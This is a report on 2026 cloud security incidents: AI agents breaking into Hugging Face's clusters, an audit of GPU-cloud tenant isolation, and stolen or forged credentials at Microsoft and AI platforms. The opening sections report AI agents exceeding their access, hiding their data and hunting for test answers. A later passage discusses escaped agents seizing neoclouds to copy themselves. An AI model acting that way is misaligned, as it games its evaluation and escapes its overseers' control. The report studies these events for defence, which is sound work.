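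GLM-5.2 was most useful for decoding. The agents had split, compressed and encrypted much of their data, and a plain text search found only a quarter of the secrets the investigators recovered. The model worked out the scheme and found the key, which the agents had left scattered through their logs. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. It advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, and says this is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

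The company closed both flaws in the loader, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had touched. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution and asked users to replace their access tokens. It also tightened its clusters' admission rules and changed its alerting so that serious alerts page someone within minutes on any day of the week. *SEC536*, a SANS security course description, says Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure, a figure that the company's own disclosure does not include.

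### Old weaknesses and fast attempts

Many security specialists think the attacker was new but its methods were familiar. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* divides the attack into seven steps and argues that none would have stood out in a penetration test report from 2015. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, but not its methods. The security company Elastic says its existing detection rules already watch for this kind of behaviour, although as a vendor it has a commercial interest in saying so.

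Hugging Face agrees that the weaknesses were ordinary but writes, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." Agents can test more paths, replace failed ones faster and leave much more evidence to sort through. According to Delinea, many companies knowingly tolerate each weakness in the chain, and the hard part for an attacker was finding a sequence that joined them across systems run by different teams. An attacker who can keep trying after thousands of failures is more likely to find such a sequence.

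The record supports the first reading more firmly than the second. Every link in the attack has a known fix, and the fixes are the same whether or not the attacker is a person. The agents gained two clusters in one second because of the shared credential, and a person who held it could have been almost as quick. The second reading, about speed, has weaker support because nobody has measured how long a skilled human team would have needed on the same systems. The threat-intelligence team estimates that people would have taken weeks or months to do what the agents did in under nine hours, but human intruders spend much of that time lying low to avoid notice.

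Still, the agents were unusually persistent. They averaged more than five actions a minute over the whole of 11 July and kept going through the weekend. A human team with good scripts might match that rate for a while, but it would have to fund the work and decide whether the target was worth it. This mainly affects defenders' priorities. A company could once reasonably put off fixing a storage role or secret that granted too much access, because few attackers would find the path to it. That delay is harder to justify now that attackers can try every path with little effort.

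### Gaps in the record

Hugging Face recovered the 17,613 actions from its own logs and from logs it retrieved from the agents' outside machine. There may have been more, because the agents ran the private-network software without writing its state to disk or sending logs to its maker, and Hugging Face decoded most but not all of their hidden data.

Some actions would also have left little trace. Trackr.live notes that someone with root on a node can read secrets already loaded there without sending Kubernetes a request it would log. A forged token looks like a real one to any server that trusts the signing key. The list of credentials the agents touched could therefore be incomplete, which is a good reason to replace credentials that aren't on it too. Network logs that show no bulk copying can rule out the theft of a large database, but not the theft of a password, which is only a few bytes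 long.

Outside sources confirm only parts of the story. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to the timeline, so it is not Hugging Face's account alone, but both companies have a stake in it. At the end of July, noze noted that no independent forensic report existed. The most detailed outside investigation since then, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), examined how the models behaved at OpenAI, not what happened inside Hugging Face's clusters. The files from the public repositories are independent evidence, but they cover less than nine hours, on Saturday evening and overnight.

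Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted the answers to their test. The recovered files support this, since one of the tools searched the cluster for the name of the test. Other tools searched much more widely, looking through disk backups and the startup logs of virtual machines. The threat-intelligence team found nothing in the tools that distinguished them from those of an attacker with broader aims. The agents' logs also don't show who else downloaded the credentials while the repositories were public.

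## An audit of 25 GPU cloud providers in 2026

Between April and July 2026, the research company SemiAnalysis tested clusters from 25 GPU cloud providers. The testers started with only the account and machines that a provider gives any customer. At some providers, a customer could see information about other customers, and at one, a customer could run code in another customer's environment. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) published the results on 30 August in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*.

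Neoclouds now hold some of the most valuable models and data in the industry. OpenAI, Google and Meta rent GPUs from them. IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments for the year at about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda.

### How the testers worked

While preparing the third edition of ClusterMAX, its rating of GPU clouds, SemiAnalysis examined 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth and others briefly. It had planned only to check whether software was up to date, as in earlier editions, but ended up running full security audits free of charge. It also interviewed providers and their customers about design choices that nobody can observe from inside a rented machine.

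The testers looked only for known weaknesses. Most findings were either programs older than the version that fixed a published flaw or configuration mistakes by the provider. Some of the flaws had been public for more than three years. An old version number proves that the provider has not installed the fix, but not that an attacker could exploit the flaw on that system. For some findings, the testers went further and read metadata, such as machine names and workloads, and other data across tenant boundaries, and broke out of containers. When they ran code across the boundary between two tenants, both tenants were their own.

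Nanos and colleagues told each provider what they had found, how to reproduce it and how to fix it, and set a 90-day deadline. They report that no provider missed it. They checked some fixes themselves and accepted the provider's written word for others, but do not say how many fell into each group. When a provider was slow or hostile, they informed its customers, prospective customers and investors. That probably sped up fixes, but it also gives a rating company a lot of power over the firms it rates.

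The audit can't show how common any flaw is among providers, because Nanos and colleagues describe most flaws through one or two examples, withhold most of the providers' names and seldom say how many providers had the same problem. The sample is also not random, since it includes only providers that agreed to supply a cluster. The previous edition, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), rated 84 providers and tracked 209. Providers that volunteer for a test may be more careful than the rest, in which case the audit understates the problem.

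SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest. It sells research on the same industry, and an alarming article draws attention to its ratings and its free program for checking software versions. SemiAnalysis describes its testing as independent. Outside sources have confirmed one case, the most serious.

### A Kubernetes control plane shared by tenants

A provider that sells Kubernetes to many customers has to decide which parts they will share. In the cheapest arrangement, each tenant gets a namespace, a named section of one large cluster, and all tenants use the same API, scheduler and database. The open-source program vCluster instead gives each tenant a separate control plane. Tenants' containers still run on the same machines in its "shared nodes" mode, while its "private nodes" mode also gives each tenant its own machines.

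*For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), published by vCluster, the company behind the program, explains the difference. A separate control plane keeps one tenant from sending commands through another's, but it does not stop a container from breaking out onto a machine that both tenants use. Even with private nodes, the provider also has to put each tenant's machines on a separate virtual network.

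One provider in the audit used shared nodes, contrary to vCluster's documentation. The testers could see other tenants' namespace names, node labels and hardware, which led them to investigate further. They found that all the software on the cluster was at least two years out of date, the rules meant to block traffic between tenants did not work properly, and the kubelet, the Kubernetes agent on each node, was reachable at a public internet address. Together, these faults opened three possible routes to stealing other tenants' credentials and running code on their systems. In an afternoon, the testers built a working demonstration of one route, targeting a second tenant that the provider had set up for them.

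One of the real customers sharing that cluster was a company that sells access to open models, partly through the marketplace OpenRouter. Nanos and colleagues report that they read data across tenants, including on model services open to the public through such marketplaces. They say every tenant on this cluster could have read the prompts of the company's users with a trivial exploit. An intruder might also have been able to change the answers those users received, which may be the greater danger because some developers let AI agents run whatever commands a model suggests without asking. An intruder in the provider's cluster could therefore run commands on the machines of people who had never heard of the provider. The testers describe control over the answers only as a possibility and do not report having changed any.

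After several reminders from the testers over a few months, the provider repaired the cluster, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following vCluster's recommendations. vCluster confirms the testers' account of the fault and says it helped with the redesign. However, it sells products for running private nodes, so it profits from the advice it gives.

vCluster admits that its own program is partly why providers end up with shared nodes. It designed the program in 2021 for large companies that wanted to divide a cluster among their own teams, where a weak boundary is often acceptable. CoreWeave, now one of the largest neoclouds, used it with shared nodes in an early product, found the isolation too weak for unrelated customers and spent years building its own Kubernetes service. Smaller providers have since repeated the mistake. Ray's makers similarly assumed that everyone who could reach its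 job service was trusted.

### One token for every tenant's data

Providers usually give customers a dashboard that shows how their machines are performing. The dashboard draws on a database of measurements from the whole fleet, so the provider must ensure that each customer receives only their own. It should enforce this in the database by giving each customer a token that grants read access only to that customer's data.

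At one provider, the testers' dashboard showed a machine that belonged to somebody else. They reported it, and later found that the provider separated tenants in the dashboards but not in the database. Anyone who took the token behind the testers' dashboard and queried the database directly could read every tenant's measurements and logs.

The tenants included banks, telecom companies, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of the country where the test took place. The testers could see how busy each tenant's GPUs were, how full its file systems were, the names of its projects and how many requests its models answered. They could also see the customers of tenants that resell GPUs. They did not report seeing any model weights or training data. Project names and workloads can be sensitive for an intelligence agency, and they would help an attacker choose a target.

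The open monitoring services that Lava counted on the internet exposed similar data about single servers, but here one token exposed such data for a whole provider. A scan from outside would not have found this exposure. vCluster advises operators to check whether they separate tenants in the data itself or only in the interface. A provider can test this by querying the database with a customer's token.

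### InfiniBand keys

A provider can separate tenants on an Ethernet network by giving each a virtual network. Juniper's *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric* describes a design that does this for the fast network between GPUs, whether a tenant has whole servers or only some of a server's GPUs. InfiniBand, which many training clusters use instead, has no such virtual networks and relies on a set of keys.

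These keys are numbers that a device must present for another device to accept its request. NVIDIA's security guidelines for InfiniBand describe them as access tokens that play no part in encryption. However, an article for cloud providers on NVIDIA's developer site describes tenants on one InfiniBand network as "cryptographically and logically separated". The guidelines are more accurate. The keys work only if the hardware enforces them and the operator has set them correctly.

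Three keys matter most for the audit:

- The partition key determines which machines can communicate. The subnet manager, the program that configures the network, assigns machines to partitions, and a machine can't choose its own.
- The management key stops an unauthorized machine from changing the configuration of network devices.
- The subnet administration key protects the network's central records, so that an outsider can't add or remove entries.

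One provider had created a separate partition but left the default one active and set the subnet administration key incorrectly. A single query with a standard diagnostic tool returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, some belonging to other customers and some to the provider. The testers stopped there and told the provider to delete the default partition and change the key.

This finding is probably older than the rest of the audit. Nanos and colleagues say that one provider's marketing staff asked them twice in April 2026 to remove or rephrase a sentence about visible endpoints because it might harm the brand. They kept the sentence but corrected the date of the test, which they had completed in November 2025. The provider's engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025.

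At another provider, the testers had four nodes and could find 80 on the network. The provider had correctly placed the four in their own partition, but it had also made them full members of the default partition, which contained every node. It had not set a management key. This was more serious than the visible names, because the key prevents a tenant's machine from changing the network for everyone. The testers did not try to reconfigure anything.

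The same errors kept the four nodes from reaching each other over InfiniBand. A customer would have complained about that within hours, since no training job could run, but would have had no reason to notice the other 76 nodes. Providers therefore tend to hear about faults that break the network but not about faults that leave it too open, unless somebody tests for them.

The provider said that it had not finished commissioning the cluster and had omitted the key in its rush to hand over the machines. This makes the case weaker evidence about clusters in normal service, though paying customers also want their machines quickly. The servers also had no active firewall, and a single provider key gave root access to every node. Anyone who stole that key could have controlled the whole cluster, regardless of how it was partitioned.

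Even careful operators find InfiniBand hard to share securely. Oracle, which offers InfiniBand in its own cloud, writes that InfiniBand's designers did not have hostile tenants in mind, and calls it "notoriously difficult" to secure when tenants have root access to whole machines.

### Management controllers and network cards

A BMC controls a server from below its operating system, so only the provider should be able to reach it. Providers normally put BMCs on a management network that tenants' machines can't connect to. Nanos and colleagues report that they could learn about other tenants through this network at some providers, which had left it open. They don't say how many providers did so or give an example, and they don't claim to have logged in to another tenant's BMC. The exposure is still serious because a tenant who can reach the network can try to break into every BMC on it.

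The audit also covers DPUs in more detail, particularly NVIDIA's BlueField cards. The card holds the firewall rules and routes for each tenant's private network, but appears to the server as an ordinary network card. This works if nobody on the server can change what the card does.

BlueField cards trust the server by default, so the server's administrator can reach the card's processor through a private link called RShim and even install a new operating system on it. This is sensible for a company that runs its own servers. But GPU clouds often rent out whole servers with root access, which gives the tenant the same access to the card that is supposed to control the tenant's traffic.

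NVIDIA also provides a zero-trust mode, which disables the link and prevents the server from replacing the card's firmware. Nanos and colleagues checked for the link at only a handful of providers and found it on at least one server, but did not report using it. They also point to CVE-2025-23299, a flaw in the cards' management interface that may let a highly privileged user run code there. The public advisory does not identify the link as a way to reach that flaw, so the danger they describe is plausible but unproven. Even without that flaw, the open link is a serious fault because it can be used to install new software on the card.

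### Containers and virtual machines

Some providers separate customers on the same server only with containers. All containers on a server share the kernel, the core of the operating system, and on a GPU server they also depend on NVIDIA's Container Toolkit for access to the GPUs. A flaw in the kernel or the toolkit can let a customer break out of their container.

CVE-2025-23266 is a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, part of which runs as root on the host before a container starts. Vulnerable versions accepted certain settings from the container's image, which the customer supplies, so a malicious image could make the toolkit run the customer's code as root. The customer needed only the right to start a container of their choice, which is what a GPU cloud sells. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 by keeping those settings away from the privileged part.

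The testers built a harmless image that recorded whether the toolkit had run the image's code, and found several providers where it had. On these platforms they escaped the container and gained root on the virtual machine running it, which had its own kernel and shared only the underlying hardware with its neighbours. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine. An attacker would have needed a second flaw to do that and reach another customer, but the first would have been enough on a platform that separates customers only with containers.

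A virtual machine is a stronger boundary, but researchers broke out of some in 2026. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* describes Januscape, a flaw in the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Most servers use the affected code only when they run one virtual machine inside another. In October, the researcher Paulos Yibelo disclosed PwnEscape, a flaw in the network code of the host's kernel, and later used it to take over a host from inside a small Firecracker virtual machine. According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, he ran Firecracker without the restrictions that operators normally add, and Amazon said its main services were not affected.

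Customers cannot fix a flaw in the host from inside a virtual machine, so the provider has to patch the host and restart it. On a training cluster, restarting one host interrupts the whole job. This gives providers a reason to delay patches, and the audit suggests many do. Only a handful of the providers tested tracked security bulletins automatically. Most of the others installed updates on a fixed schedule, monthly or less often.

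Large providers also run outdated software. Microsoft's Azure, which has the second-highest ClusterMAX rating, Gold, passed the checks for several programs but used an NVIDIA driver older than the recommended minimum. An unnamed provider with the lower Bronze rating failed all four checks that Nanos and colleagues compare, including those for network card firmware and Docker, a common container program. Its Docker version was in the range affected by a flaw that could give a malicious container root access to the host.

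AI tools that find flaws are part of the case for faster patching. Nanos and colleagues expected these tools to have caused a surge in published vulnerabilities, but by August they found no clear rise for the Linux kernel, Kubernetes, Docker or NVIDIA's driver. They did find a rise for NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software as a whole, though they think growing use might also explain it. Security companies that sell AI tools are less cautious. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that one of them, Depthfirst, counted 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year and concluded that containers are no longer a security boundary. A total for one year does not by itself show a rise, but the advice to put a virtual machine around untrusted containers doesn't depend on one, because an attacker needs only a single flaw that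 the provider has not patched.

In its criteria, which appear in vCluster's *AI Cloud Providers · ClusterMAX™ Criteria Guide*, SemiAnalysis asks providers to install new versions of the toolkit automatically and to join an NVIDIA programme that supplies patches before NVIDIA publishes the flaws. Early patches are especially useful because attackers can learn what to look for on the day a flaw is published.

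### What a tenant still shares after renting whole machines

The largest AI companies avoid many of these problems by renting whole servers without the provider's virtual machines or containers, an arrangement called bare metal. They generally give the provider only read access to their systems. Bare metal keeps other customers' containers off a company's servers, but the company still uses the provider's networks, storage and management software.

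| What tenants share | Containers on one server | Virtual machines on one server | Whole servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system kernel | Yes | No | No |
| Server hardware, BMC and DPU | At the same time | At the same time | One tenant after another |
| Main network and storage systems | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| The provider's management and monitoring software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nearly all the InfiniBand faults in the audit would affect a tenant that rents whole servers, and so would the storage errors. Some providers did not properly check which tenant could open which storage volume, or they let customers reach the network underneath the virtual one. Encrypting a workload's memory can protect it from some of the provider's software, but it doesn't correct a faulty InfiniBand partition key.

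Bare metal also gives each tenant more power over the hardware. A tenant with root on the whole server may have a direct path to its DPU or firmware if the provider has left the DPU in its default mode, whereas a customer inside a virtual machine normally has none. The provider no longer has to isolate tenants sharing a server from each other, but it does have to isolate each tenant from the devices that control the server.

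The next tenant also depends on that boundary. Providers usually reinstall the operating system when a server changes hands, though some in the audit did not. Reinstallation erases the server's disks, but the DPU keeps its operating system and firmware in its own memory, so a former tenant's changes there survive and could interfere with the new tenant's traffic. The same reasoning applies to the BMC and other devices with their own firmware. Nanos and colleagues recommend that providers reinstall the DPU's software and firmware between tenants. They found no DPU that a former tenant had altered, but a customer would struggle to notice one because the DPU appears to the server as a plain network card.

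### The argument about neoclouds

In September 2026, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that "neoclouds have limited cybersecurity". He predicted that the next AI agents to escape their operators' control would try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves, and he urged companies with strong security models to help protect neoclouds. Nikesh Arora, the head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, publicly offered the company's products, as Asianet Newsable reported.

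The audit supports Sutskever's first claim for at least some providers, but that isn't enough to support the prediction. To run copies of itself, an agent would need its own weights, which its developer presumably guards, or it would have to use a model whose weights are public. It would also need an account or a way in from outside, which the kubelets with public addresses might have offered. Hijacking the GPUs would be less of an obstacle, since the ShadowRay intruders did it for months with much simpler tools. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were looking for the answers to a test and are not known to have tried to copy themselves.

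No provider seems to have answered Sutskever directly. Asianet Newsable published his warning alongside general statements from CoreWeave and Nebius. CoreWeave said that it builds security into its whole cloud, from access management to encryption and network controls. Nebius pointed to stronger controls and a partnership with the security company CrowdStrike. Both companies listed protections that a good provider should have, but neither explained in its statement how it separates tenants or who has tested that separation.

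In November, Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, wrote that he had spoken to leading neoclouds that did not understand the basics of tenant isolation or physical security. He said he had found only one whose safeguards were good enough to consider for his customers' work. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds* notes that Nebius had just announced Databricks as a customer, after what it called a rigorous evaluation. Wendell did not publish his criteria or say how many providers he had looked at. But his account agrees with the audit, and he has less to gain from it than a company that sells security products or ratings.

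By then an intrusion at a cloud provider had harmed companies and people further down the supply chain. On 23 October, a provider that hosted development machines for Fireworks AI, which serves open models to developers, had a security problem. The next day the intruders used their access to the provider to enter Fireworks' systems and run unauthorized work there, according to a company statement that Inc. Russia summarised. They reached customers' datasets and model weights. Uber had to notify almost 150,000 drivers that someone had stolen their personal data, and the intruders began an attack on the software company Cursor with a key it had given Fireworks. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that an outsider had hacked the provider's system. Neither account names the provider, calls it a neocloud or identifies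 the control that failed, so the case can't confirm any particular finding of the audit.

Other intrusions that autumn depended on stolen passwords and keys. TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach* (2026) reports that in November intruders used stolen login credentials to get into several customers' clusters on Rackspace's shared Kubernetes service. The security company Wiz counted at least 14 AI development platforms with incidents in October and early November but found no common flaw, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). SemiAnalysis had found little statistical evidence of an AI effect in August, but by the end of November its *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) described "the biggest change in the history of cybersecurity" and said that neoclouds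 and inference providers were becoming targets.

Money may explain why providers are slow to improve. IT-Online, citing the analysts GlobalData, reports that neoclouds spend far more cash than they generate and must build and equip each site long before it earns anything. This gives them a strong incentive to hand over machines early, as the provider with the missing management key did. vCluster says changing the isolation model later is expensive because everything else depends on it. Customers can press for better security before they sign. Nanos and colleagues report that security chiefs at AI companies now take part in negotiations with providers, where they can ask for zero-trust DPUs and a test from inside a second tenant.

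## Stolen and forged credentials at cloud providers, 2023 to 2026

In the GPU-cloud audit, tenants could see each other because they shared machines, networks or monitoring software. Customers of a large cloud provider also share its identity service, which controls every login. In 2023, intruders with one stolen Microsoft key read the mail of 22 organisations without first breaking into any of their computers. In October 2026, other intruders targeted the credentials that customers had stored with AI development platforms. At Hugging Face, a shared connector credential similarly linked clusters, but these all belonged to one company.

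### How one key can open many customers' accounts

When a user logs in, the identity service checks the password and issues a token, a short digital document that names the user and the service the user may access. The user's browser or program sends the token with each request. That service, such as a mail server or file store, never receives the password and usually doesn't contact the identity service.

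A digital signature makes this possible. The identity service uses its private signing key to compute a signature over the token's contents. Other services use the matching public key to check that the signature came from that signing key and that nobody has altered the contents. The public key cannot produce signatures, so the provider can publish it.

Besides verifying the signature, the service has to check that the provider uses the signing key for this kind of account, that the token is meant for this service and tenant, and that it has not expired.

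Anyone who steals the signing key can forge a token for any user the key covers, and services will accept it. If a service skips one of the other checks, a genuine token from one tenant may give access to another tenant's account. Dividing the network into zones does not stop either attack, because the request arrives over the internet like any customer's. A new password or a second login step does not help either, because the attacker never logs in. A cloud provider's signing key can cover millions of accounts, while Slurm's shared key gives a thief the same power over one cluster.

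### What the stolen Microsoft key opened

The fullest account of the 2023 intrusion is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a public-private panel that examined major cyber incidents for the US government, interviewed 20 organisations, and Microsoft cooperated with the review.

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's sources linked the group to the Chinese government. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

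The attackers had forged their tokens with a stolen key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Companies and governments use a separate identity system with its own keys, and Microsoft (2023) explained after the intrusion that each kind of key should be valid only in its own system. The stolen key should therefore have given access only to personal mailboxes. By 2023 it should not have worked at all, because Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021.

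Two failures allowed the key to work beyond consumer accounts. Microsoft listed consumer and enterprise public keys together because some customers wanted a single place to look them up. It also did not adequately update the software libraries that its own developers and its partners used to check tokens, and those libraries did not distinguish between the two kinds of key. Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, therefore accepted signatures made with a consumer key on tokens for government accounts.

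Microsoft's other failure was that it did not regularly replace, or rotate, its consumer keys. It had automated rotation for enterprise keys but still replaced consumer keys by hand, and rarely. In 2021 it linked a major cloud outage to this manual process and stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old.

Together, the two failures let the key open essentially any Exchange Online account. It could also have opened other applications, from Microsoft or outside companies, that accepted consumer accounts or made the same mistake in checking tokens. Microsoft found evidence of misuse only in Exchange Online and believes that, to avoid detection, the group targeted only a few of the accounts it could have opened.

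### How the State Department noticed

The State Department's security team saw unusual access to its mail on 15 June 2023. The next day, the team's own detection rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule compared logged activity of programs opening messages with the normal pattern. It had produced false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and called Microsoft, which had not noticed the intrusion.

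Microsoft supplied that log only with its premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. The licence alone would not have been enough. The Board heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to do so.

Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and on its early advice Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices. On 26 June Microsoft discovered that the intruders' tokens had a valid signature but had not come from its identity system. The Board's dates are not entirely consistent, because its timeline has Microsoft invalidating the key on 24 June, two days earlier. After the key was invalidated, any new token signed with it had to be the intruders', which helped Microsoft establish whose mail they had targeted.

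The other victims could do little to check what Microsoft told them. Microsoft first gave the Commerce Department 21 June as the date the intruders took its data, but logs it supplied later showed access from 6 June. Commerce could not check the dates itself because Microsoft switched on its detailed logs only after the intrusion. Congressman Don Bacon thought Microsoft's warning email might be a fraud, so he ignored its link and changed his password directly. That would not have kept the intruders out, because they did not need his password.

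### What the Board blamed

The Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was "inadequate". Automatic rotation, continued manual rotation or an alert for old keys would have made the key useless by 2023. A correct check on the type of key would have protected every enterprise customer. Microsoft could also have watched for tokens that differed from those its own software generates.

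The Board also criticised what Microsoft told the public. In September 2023 the company wrote that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when it fails. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. By then Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses and still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. It suspected a link to a 2021 break-in, in which the same group got in through the computer of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought, but it had no direct evidence. Microsoft can't be sure that it has closed the route until it knows how the key got out.

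The technical findings are convincing because each follows from how the tokens worked. The judgement on culture is harder to verify because it depends partly on a comparison with Google, Amazon and Oracle. All three compete with Microsoft, and the Board describes their controls from meetings with them. But the judgement also rests on Microsoft's decision to stop rotating keys and its slow correction, which can be assessed without a comparison.

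### A token that worked in the wrong tenant

In July 2025, the Dutch researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way into Microsoft's enterprise identity service, Entra ID, that did not require a stolen key. *One Token to rule them all* describes how Microsoft's services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to act for a user when contacting each other. Mollema obtained a genuine token in his own test tenant. An old programming interface for managing Entra ID accepted the token without properly checking which tenant it came from, so he could act as any user in another tenant, including its most powerful administrators.

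An administrator at that level can take over or create accounts and extend that control to the customer's mail, files and everything it runs on Microsoft Azure. For an AI company, that would include any GPU servers it rents there. Mollema believes the flaw exposed every Entra ID tenant, except probably those in Microsoft's separate national clouds. Because many companies have guest accounts in each other's tenants, he estimated that an attacker could have gathered within minutes what was needed to compromise most tenants. The missing check is not in doubt, but the speed is an extrapolation, because he tried the individual steps only in his own test tenants.

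Customers could not have protected themselves, because Actor tokens bypassed the access policies customers can set, and nobody could revoke a token during its 24 hours of validity. Microsoft did not log the creation of these tokens, and the old interface did not log reads.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had a fix in place worldwide three days later. On 6 August, Microsoft also stopped customers' applications from obtaining Actor tokens for that interface. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), rates the flaw's severity 10 out of 10. In a notice on 4 September, Microsoft told customers they did not need to do anything. That was accurate, but SecurityWeek objected that it disguised how much harm a hostile state could have done with the flaw. Mollema published his account on 17 September.

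Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records, but outsiders can verify this only in part. Changes made with an Actor token usually left an unusual entry in the customer's log, showing an administrator's address next to the name of a Microsoft product. Mollema published a search for such entries. An intruder who only read the directory would have left no trace that the customer could find.

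Practical 365 points out that the flaw went undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative, the security programme Microsoft announced after the 2023 intrusion. In both cases, a service verified that a token's signature was genuine but failed to check what the token should give access to.

### Credentials stored with AI platforms, October 2026

An intruder can steal credentials instead of forging them if customers have left them in one place. Developers who build AI applications on a hosted platform usually give it the keys their programs need for databases, other clouds and paid AI models. The platform stores these keys as environment variables.

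NVIDIA's Brev, a platform for working on rented cloud machines, sets up the SSH keys that customers use to log in to those machines and run commands. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports unauthorised activity on the platform between 4 and 20 October 2026. NVIDIA warned affected customers that the intruders might have obtained their keys, and it replaced the keys on their machines. A stolen key could have given control of a machine, depending on the key's permissions and the machine's other protections. NVIDIA said it had found no evidence of misuse, but it did not disclose how the intruders got in or whether they reached customers' data.

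On 30 October, Wiz listed nine AI developer platforms with incidents, including Fireworks AI, Zeabur, OpenCode, Lightning AI, Warp and Northflank, and it later added Brev. Public reports describe intruders searching for stored environment variables, especially those containing keys to AI models. Wiz had too little evidence to attribute all the intrusions to one group.

The most detailed account comes from Railway, a hosting platform that found an intrusion on 20 October. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the company's report, the intruders used an unknown flaw in the system that builds customers' programs to get internal credentials. They used these to copy some of Railway's source code, which they studied for further weaknesses. They found a misconfigured trust relationship between two systems, which led them to the credentials for decrypting customers' environment variables.

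Railway calculated that the intruders could have read the variables of at most 1.85% of its workspaces, or about 100,000. Fraudulent use of AI services with stolen credentials came to about $740,000. Railway said it removed the intruders on 21 October after a 26-hour effort, during which they used AI agents to search for new ways in.

Other platforms had weaker internal barriers. Chainstack, a blockchain infrastructure company also on Wiz's list, had put a test system's monitoring dashboard on the internet with its default administrator password. According to The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026), the intruder found machine credentials there that also worked in production, and reached production three days later. Trend Micro's (2026) analysis of an earlier breach found that anyone with internal access at Vercel, another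 hosting platform, could read variables that customers had not marked as sensitive.

Stolen credentials can also cause a second breach long after the first. Zeabur said that credentials taken in August might have enabled the October attack, which affected 321,810 accounts and more than 3.2 million environment-variable records. Cybernews' *Vibe coding platform Zeabur collapses after back-to-back breaches expose 3.2M records* (2026) reports that the company, with seven listed employees, will close by the end of the year. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) describes a broader pattern of groups using credentials that others had stolen months earlier.

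Wiz traced the use of two companies' stolen keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Infobae reports that someone tested each key with a single request within 30 minutes of its theft. Heavy use of the first key began on the fourth day and reached about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. The second key turned up after seven days in what looked like a resale operation, where one internet address made about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours, or 36 a second. The two companies' combined bill would have exceeded $100,000 at list prices. Two cases can't establish how most thieves behave, but they suggest that a day or two of little activity after a breach doesn't make a key safe to leave active.

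Fireworks AI's first incident, which it detected on 6 October, also involved stored variables. The intruders used internal company credentials to read the variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of accounts. Fireworks initially said it had no evidence that they had accessed models or training data. UNN, relaying Bloomberg, reports that a later investigation found access to datasets and partly finished models. Fireworks announced similar losses after its second incident, so the press may have confused the two.

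### The report of a breach at Cloud One

*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026), published by Reuters on 27 November 2026, reported an intrusion into a cloud platform that combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google. The Air Force uses the platform for applications that handle pay, logistics, munitions records and air-defence data. According to the text carried by Global News, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters of the breach, and two of them said staff had discovered it during an upgrade within the previous month or so.

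Only one unnamed source said that the intruders had reached the control plane, and that they did so through a software vulnerability. The source compared the control plane to a universal remote that intruders could in theory use to check the status of aircraft or the movement of spare parts. Reuters could not establish who the intruders were, how far they got or whether they took any data. The Air Force has not confirmed the breach and declined to comment on the security of specific systems. TechRadar's *US Air Force cloud computing platform reportedly hacked in worrying cyberattack* (2026) repeats the Reuters account in firmer language but adds no confirmation.

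Nothing in these reports indicates a stolen or forged credential, but if the source is right, the intruders were in a position to affect many applications at once. Reuters' sources said the Air Force responded by blocking updates to applications on the platform, just as companies were disclosing a new batch of serious software flaws. Some users lost their administrator rights, and the Air Force paused moving more applications to Cloud One.

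### Defences and where they stop

Frequent replacement limits how long a stolen signing key works. The Board recommends rotating keys automatically, for example every month, and monitoring the rotation system itself. Monitoring matters because a faulty replacement can lock out legitimate users, and Microsoft left its 2016 key in service because it feared another outage. Even monthly rotation would have left Storm-0558 time to read a lot of mail, since it had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

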